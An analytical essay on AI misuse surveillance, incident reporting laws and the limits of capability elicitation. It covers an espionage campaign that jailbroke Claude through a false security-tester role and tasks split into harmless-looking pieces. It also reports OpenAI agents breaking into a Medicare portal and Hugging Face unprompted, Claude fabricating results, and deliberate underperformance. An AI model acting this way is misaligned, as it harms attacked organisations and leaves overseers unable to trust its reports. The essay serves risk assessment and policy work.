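Reporting ratios work best for injuries that are rare without the drug. They are much less useful when a drug makes a common illness more common, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor that the FDA approved in May 1999 and Merck sold as Vioxx. Rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks, but these are already common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug.

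A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The clearest answer came from a trial that Merck ran to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a ratio of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

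Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, more than five years after approval. The group taking the drug had one extra event for roughly every 140 people treated for a year. The FDA's David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Rofecoxib is therefore a poor advertisement for waiting. But follow-up research did find the harm, and Merck could stop selling the drug.

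### What a provider can see

A company that hosts an AI model has almost the opposite problem from a drug regulator. It can count the requests it receives and scan them for signs of misuse, so it has a denominator, but it usually can't see what happened next or who was really asking.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Because this number counts only the misuse Anthropic detected, it could rise because of either more misuse or better detection.

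Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose cases that were notable rather than typical. Only one, a case of distillation (training another model on a model's answers), involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

How reassuring that is depends on how much misuse the company catches. If monitors detect each successful misuse with probability q, independently, the chance that they miss all m of them is

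(1 − q)^m

If q, the chance of noticing any one success, is 50%, five successes would all go unnoticed only about 3% of the time, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that there had been few. Hazell and Shakir's figure for the share of drug harms that reach regulators is 6%. If q were that low, 48 successes would all go unnoticed about 5% of the time. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes that testers recognise every success.

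A provider could estimate q by hiring people to pose as misusers, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team caught. The estimate would be too high if real misusers were better at hiding than the people hired.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known misuse report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

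The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Their software passed these tasks to several copies of Claude, which scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

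Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check all of its results.

Outside security researchers disputed parts of this account in interviews with Ars Technica that November. They doubted that attackers could get so much independent work out of a model when other users could not, and compared the campaign to using hacking tools that have automated similar work for years. Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could have used to check its claims. The 80–90% figure is also a share of the work, which is hard to measure and gives little indication of how much better the attackers did than they would have without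 Claude.

The first objection is weaker now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, so it is no longer hard to believe that an agent could do most of the work in an attack. But nobody outside Anthropic can verify the figures for this campaign.

Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't provide a success rate that applies to other attackers. "A handful out of 30" describes one skilled group, which we know about only because Anthropic caught it. Comparisons between models can also suffer from confounding by indication. If the most skilled attackers choose the most capable models, attacks that use those models will succeed more often partly because of the attackers' skill. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attacks, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI.

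Misuse reports are much more useful as evidence about elicitation. The campaign revealed a method that a real threat actor had found and could afford, using mostly freely available hacking tools. Capability testers who had not tried giving Claude a false role and splitting the attack into parts would have learned that their own search for methods was incomplete.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the method used by every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone. Publicly available software now reproduces much of it. As the method spreads, average uplift can move closer to attainable capability.

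### The Medicare portal breach

Field evidence is less useful if it arrives late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards, so this case is about a company monitoring its own systems, not its customers.

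Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
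| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The harm seems to have been small. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the delay would have been the same for a more damaging breach that nobody noticed.

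OpenAI found the incident only when it searched billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* links that review to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and should have given notice sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

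By the time of that hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. A company that searches harder finds more incidents, which is known as detection bias, so this difference alone does not show that Anthropic's agents are safer.

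### Reporting laws

Governments have started to require incident reports from AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

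The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

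Three of the four apply only if someone has already been harmed. At a state hearing in August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, says it is "far from clear" whether California, New York or Illinois law required anyone to report the attack. The Medicare breach caused no injuries and little damage, so it looks even less likely to qualify.

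Drug regulators ask about suspected and moderate harms as well as deaths because those reports let them notice problems early. A break-in that does little damage is valuable evidence for the same reason. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. California published its own recommendations for further legislation in November.

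A broader definition would have helped in the Medicare case, but only with the second delay, between discovering the incident and reporting it. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so the deadline would not have led OpenAI to look for one sooner. OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report an incident it discovered on 12 August.

The California Legislature exempted companies' reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether ten reports describe ten different methods of misuse or the same one.

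The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has occurred, though it includes serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure as well as injury.

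### When waiting is defensible

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law is an attempt to get better evidence while the technology develops.

The total harm from waiting for field evidence is roughly the number of harmful events that happen before someone can stop them, multiplied by the harm each one does. For the invented drug, regulators would receive 20 reports after about 330 cases of liver failure. Those cases would be terrible, but they would occur in separate patients over months or years, and regulators could step in before there were thousands more. Most of those patients would have taken the drug because they expected it to help.

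A developer can make a similar argument for releasing a model whose main danger is small-scale fraud. Victims complain, each loss is limited, and the provider can close accounts and change the model's safeguards. The argument fails if one successful misuse could start a pandemic, because even a perfect reporting system would be too late if it responded after the first event.

Misusers also have good reason to hide, unlike most patients with a side effect. The espionage group disguised its requests, and Anthropic describes a criminal who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker can also split the work among several companies' models so that no provider sees the whole plan.

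If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't see how people use their copies or close their accounts. Merck could stop selling rofecoxib, but when an AI developer removes a model from its website, every downloaded copy still works. Victims and investigators may still learn about misuse, but the developer can do little in response except avoid publishing a similar model.

### Retesting hosted models

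Relying on field evidence is much easier to justify when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer can watch for failed attempts at misuse as well as successful ones, restrict what the model does, and test it again when someone finds a better way to use it. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and improved its detection of hacking.

Suppose a model completed 2 of 50 simulated attacks before release, using the best method its testers had found. Six months later, a misuse report describes attackers who split their work among several agents. The testers try this method on practice tasks, then use it on 50 new simulated attacks of the same kind, and the model completes 15. The model has not changed, but the estimate of what it can do has risen from 4% to 30%. The provider can now limit the model's hacking abilities to approved users, which it might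 have done at release if the testers had known about the method.

Retesting would be worthwhile after any serious misuse report, and whenever a new tool, prompting method or form of fine-tuning becomes available. Retesting on a regular schedule would also help, because a provider can't count on hearing about the best methods. A forecast based on test queries would need updating at the same time if the mix of requests had changed.

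After a provider restricts a hosted model, attackers still have any malware or instructions they already obtained, and distillation can preserve some of the model's abilities in a copy the provider doesn't control. A retest six months after release also comes too late to prevent an attack in the first week.

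## What a failed search for a dangerous capability can show

Before release, a developer may have only a negative result, in which a team tried to draw a dangerous capability out of a model and failed. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the model had the capability. Let f be that chance, and let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a failed search is

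π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)]

| Chance of finding the capability if it exists (f) | Probability of the capability after a failed search, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Repeating one weak prompt barely raises f. Researchers disagree about whether testers can ever know that f is high.

### The case for lower bounds only

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. Testing each component of a dangerous task separately does not solve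 the problem, because a model that lacks one skill may learn it from material it reads during the task.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their failure to find one is in principle evidence that attackers will fail too. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators are currently better than attackers, especially state attackers, whose abilities are classified.

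In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) also treat a developer's result as a lower bound, because another team with a better harness, more computing power or different ideas may exceed it. They want developers to publish the result as a lower bound, disclose how they elicited it, and test elicitation before releasing a model's weights.

The label "lower bound" suits a successful search, but after a failed one it gives readers almost no information, because zero is a lower bound on every model's success rate. A careless test and a thorough one could both be reported as "0 of 50, lower bound", so readers need the disclosed conditions to judge f.

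### Clymer's conditional bound

Clymer defends a limited kind of upper bound in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025). He separates two questions that testers often combine, namely what people could get a model to do and what the model might do without anyone seeking it. For the first, his argument has four premises:

1. The model, its safeguards and the methods available to users stay the same for the period the claim covers.
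2. The test team is at least as good as the threat actors at getting dangerous performance out of the model.
3. The team tries in earnest on practice versions of the dangerous task, and its best result stays below a danger threshold.
4. Anyone able to do the real task with the model would also have passed the threshold on the practice version.

If all four hold, threat actors of that kind should not reach dangerous performance during that period.

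Clymer considers the second premise fairly easy to assess because it compares labour and skill. He imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber all the likely terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

It is important that he compares the team with all the attackers combined. Suppose a dangerous method exists, the team has a 50% chance of finding it, and each of 200 attackers independently has a 1% chance. The team is 50 times as likely to find it as any single attacker, but the attackers together have an 87% chance. The probability that the team misses the method and at least one attacker finds it is

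0.50 × 0.87 ≈ 43%

Even a team as likely as the whole pool to find the method can miss it when the pool doesn't. If each has a chance p of finding it, the probability that the pool succeeds and the team fails is p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. To keep that probability below 5% against these 200 attackers, the team would need about a 94% chance of finding the method. These figures assume independent searches, but the team and the attackers read the same published research and will often find or miss the same methods, which lowers the risk. Clymer's second premise therefore supports a probable bound, and that probability is high only if the team is well ahead of the attackers.

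The first premise fails for most models with public weights. Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep improving fine-tuning and scaffolding for years. For a hosted model, he suggests dividing deployment into fixed periods and retesting as methods change, which works only if the weights stay secure.

The fourth premise depends on how closely the practice task matches the real one. For example, a practice network with one way in could be harder to breach than a real company's network with a hundred.

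So the two sides disagree less about misuse than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that if a testing team searches for a dangerous capability and fails to find it, that is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. They differ mainly on whether real testing teams are stronger than the attackers.

### What a model might do unprompted

Clymer's second question is whether inputs after release could bring out dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. A skilled human team is not an obvious stand-in here, because the concern is what the model itself would do. The argument needs different premises:

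1. Testers can list the reasons why a model might perform worse in the test than after release. Clymer includes reluctance to do harmful tasks, a habit of imitating people, and deliberate underperformance.
2. Further training on similar tasks removes most of these.
3. Other evidence makes the remaining ones unlikely.

Training can only draw out an ability if someone can demonstrate good performance or recognise it. AI agents often work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training a model to copy human solutions could therefore make it perform worse. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can provide training examples of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. They conclude that evaluations cannot robustly assess the risks from a model acting on its own.

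Clymer is less pessimistic and calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. In 2025 he thought models could not yet carry out targeted underperformance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a developer who makes the same assumption today needs newer evidence.

Researchers can gather evidence by training a model to hide a known ability, then checking whether the usual elicitation procedure recovers it. If the procedure recovers all 20 abilities hidden this way, the 95% lower confidence limit on f is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. That figure applies only to abilities like the 20 in the experiment. Abilities that developers hide may be easier to recover than ones a model fails to show for other reasons, and developers can hide only abilities they already know how to elicit.

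### How imperfect tests bias the estimate

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the problem formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale, y, and assume that an AI model at level yₜ can do everything up to that level and nothing above it. Evaluators run tests along the scale and take the highest danger level they detect, ŷ, as their estimate of yₜ.

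The tests can miss things. The sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which they detect a danger near level y that the model really has. The estimate is at or below some level y only if every test between y and the true level misses, which has probability

Pr(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ from y to yₜ of r(u) du)

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the average gap between the estimate and the true level is

(1 − e^(−k·yₜ)) / k

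which approaches 1/k as the model becomes more dangerous. Bova and colleagues define bias as the average estimate minus the true level but describe it as positive. Under their own definition it is negative, since the estimate can never exceed the true level.

Suppose the true level is 10 and the developer wants to know whether the model has passed level 5. The formulas give these results:

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average underestimate | Chance of missing that the model has passed level 5 |
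|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 2.0 | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 4.6 | 41% |

The last two rows represent evaluators who have good tests for familiar dangers and few for more severe ones. Bova and colleagues expect this imbalance to be common, because competition leaves little time to build difficult tests. If the developer moves the threshold from level 5 to level 8, where the tests are weak, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 82%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

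The formula can also be turned round to give an upper limit. The chance that the true level is more than 3/k above the estimate is at most e^(−3), or about 5%, so a 95% upper limit is

ŷ + 3/k

This is the rule of three again, with the sensitivity, k, in place of the number of runs. The margin is 1.5 levels if k is 2 and 6 levels if k is 0.5. If k is 0.1, the margin is 30 levels, which is longer than the 10-level scale.

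The calculation depends on how sensitive the tests are above the highest danger level detected, where evaluators know least about this. It also assumes that each test misses independently of the others, but a poor scaffold can make a model fail them all. Adding more tests with the same scaffold would then raise the calculated sensitivity without improving the search. The calculation leaves out false positives, too, although evaluators can mistake a memorised answer for an ability. It is more useful for showing how weak tests distort an estimate than for calculating a real model's danger level.

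### Safety margins

If testers know that they tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, they can act before the measured score reaches the danger threshold. Clymer accepts imprecise elicitation as long as a safety margin accounts for it.

Toxicologists have long used such margins. They find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and divide it by uncertainty factors, typically 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable human dose is

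50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day

Toxicologists may add further factors if the study was short or the data are poor. They can defend these numbers because doses have a common unit and because, for many substances, they can compare animals with people and people with one another.

The no-effect dose is the result of a failed search for harm. A small study is more likely to miss a harm, so it tends to give a higher no-effect dose than a large one and makes the substance look safer. Under-elicitation makes an AI model look safer in the same way. Toxicologists often avoid the problem by fitting a curve to the results at all the doses and using a lower confidence limit on the dose that causes a small, fixed amount of harm.

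To justify a similar margin for AI, testers would need a record of past underestimates. For many earlier models, they could compare the score the developer measured before release with the best score anyone reached on the same tasks in the following year. If the gain was below some amount for 95% of models, that amount would be a reasonable margin for a similar new model. The record would have to include models whose scores barely changed as well as the well-known cases of large gains. It would also need updating, because newer models' capabilities may be easier or harder to elicit.

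Even with that record, testers would have to choose a scale. The table compares two large gains, one by GPT-4 Turbo with new scaffolding and one by GPT-6 Astra when ARC Prize changed the harness at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Change in score | Percentage points | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5% to 71% | 66 | 14 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% to 98.6% | 36 | 1.6 | 42 |

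The two gains are almost equal in odds but very different as ratios of scores. Doubling every score would cover Astra's gain but not GPT-4 Turbo's. None of these scales measures harm, since going from 5% to 10% on a benchmark may matter far more than going from 70% to 75% if the harder tasks are the dangerous ones.

Developers also have not said how much risk the margin should leave. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a margin is too small.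 The scores cover written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

In their early policies, some companies used a different kind of buffer. They assumed that milder "precursor" abilities would appear well before dangerous ones, leaving time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that both might appear together, for instance after elicitation improves.

### Acting on doubt about GPT-6 Astra

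In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do without a firm answer. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a high-level goal.

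On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

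OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold.

The evidence became stronger over the next two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed the model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

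OpenAI released Astra two days later with added safeguards (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The Critical designation therefore led to restrictions on hacking uses but did not prevent release.

OpenAI settled the question using Astra's successes, but the detailed examples it published cover only a few pieces of software. Judging that Astra could attack "many" systems therefore still required some extrapolation. If OpenAI had waited for that judgement before adding controls specific to Astra, it would have started up to 25 days later.

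A simple calculation supports acting early. If precautions cost c and would prevent a harm of size L, they are worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than c/L. After a failed search with f = 90%, the probability that the model has the capability is still 9% (see the table at the start of this section). If having the capability would lead to the harm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the harm is more than 11 times their cost, which the harm from a serious cyberattack could easily be.

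A standing rule based on "cannot rule out", however, needs to define what counts as ruling out a capability. If no failed search is enough, the rule applies to every model and doesn't help a developer decide which ones need stricter controls. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be at the lower "High" level, so it evidently considers some evidence sufficient, but it did not say in its August statement what result would have cleared Astra.

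Governments face the same problem. Riegler and colleagues describe a US export-control order that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

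Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting a model is a rational precaution when its developer cannot put an upper limit on the capabilities others will elicit from it. They also point out that nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to existing tools, so the two sides could not settle how serious it was.

### What a negative report must state

Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the tools available in expected use. This standard resembles Clymer's second premise. Signatories should also include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, but the code gives no formula for its size.

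Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Riegler and colleagues explain, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. To check a negative result, a regulator needs to know what the developer did.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The table compares these criteria with what a reader needs to assess a negative claim.

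| What the report should state | Why it matters | In STREAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | The claim covers only people no better at elicitation than the test team | Yes |
| Elicitation budget | A failure after one day is weaker evidence than a failure after three months | Partly: computing limits and effort spent on bypassing safeguards |
| Access | Refusals and other safeguards can hide an ability | Yes: model version and active safeguards |
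| Methods tried, including discarded ones | Readers can look for methods the team missed | Partly: methods used and major variations |
| Number of runs | It determines the statistical limit on the success rate | Yes |
| Result on held-out tasks | The confidence limit is valid only for tasks the team did not use for tuning | No separate criterion |
| Evidence that the procedure finds known abilities | It gives readers an estimate of f | No separate criterion |
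| Expiry conditions | The bound assumes a fixed deployment | Partly: near-term predictions and what would falsify the conclusion |

STREAM also calls for a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why none is appropriate, which would have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's models. Developers can keep hazardous details private if they share them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

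In one of their most useful criteria, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state a "rule out" threshold, a score that would be strong evidence that a capability is absent, and to say whether they chose it before the test. Their example is a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below the novice level of 60% on it probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill. An easy test gives testers a safety margin without requiring them to measure capabilities on a common scale, but a low score is still weak evidence if they used a bad prompt.

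Developers also need to say which score the threshold applies to. In another of STREAM's examples, a model averages 47.3% over its runs but reaches 68.8% in its best one, which used a more academic prompt. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, developers would rule the capability out if they used the average, but not if they used the best run. Testers who want to know how well the model can do should rerun the academic prompt on new questions before deciding.

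Disclosing the model version also matters because a model without safeguards can score lower than the version with them. McCaslin and colleagues note that this happened in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. Training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities, so testers should try both versions.

In a hypothetical hacking test, five specialists standing in for a small criminal group spend $100,000 and six weeks on a hosted model, using versions with and without refusals. Their report lists all 40 configurations they tried. Their procedure also recovers 18 of 20 abilities deliberately hidden in other models. They then run their best configuration once on each of 60 held-out tasks, and it fails them all.

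If those tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind, the 95% upper limit on that configuration's success rate is 4.9%. For abilities like the hidden ones, the 18 recoveries give f a 95% lower limit of about 72%. The report supports a claim about criminal groups with similar skill and money, but not about a state agency. That claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the weights leak, the developer adds new tools, or someone publishes a better method.
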